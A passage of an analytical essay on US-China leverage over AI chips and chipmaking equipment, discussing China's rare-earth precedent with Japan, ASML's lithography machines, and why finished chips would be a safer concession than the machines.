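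China may still need American chips even if it refuses to buy them. Beijing may be holding out for better chips than the H200, or protecting its own chipmakers even if that sets its AI companies back somewhat. If it had no use for American chips, it would have little reason to object to the controls. The better test of China's need is whether its companies can train competitive models on large numbers of Chinese chips.

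China's leverage can decline too. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60%. That took more than a decade, and a 60% share is still enough for China to cause serious trouble.

American leverage over chipmaking equipment may last longer than leverage over chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it sell them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. If Washington traded away part of its leverage, finished chips would be a safer concession than the machines. Chips become outdated within a few years, but the machines would help China make its own advanced chips, which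 would permanently reduce what the United States could offer or withhold in later negotiations.
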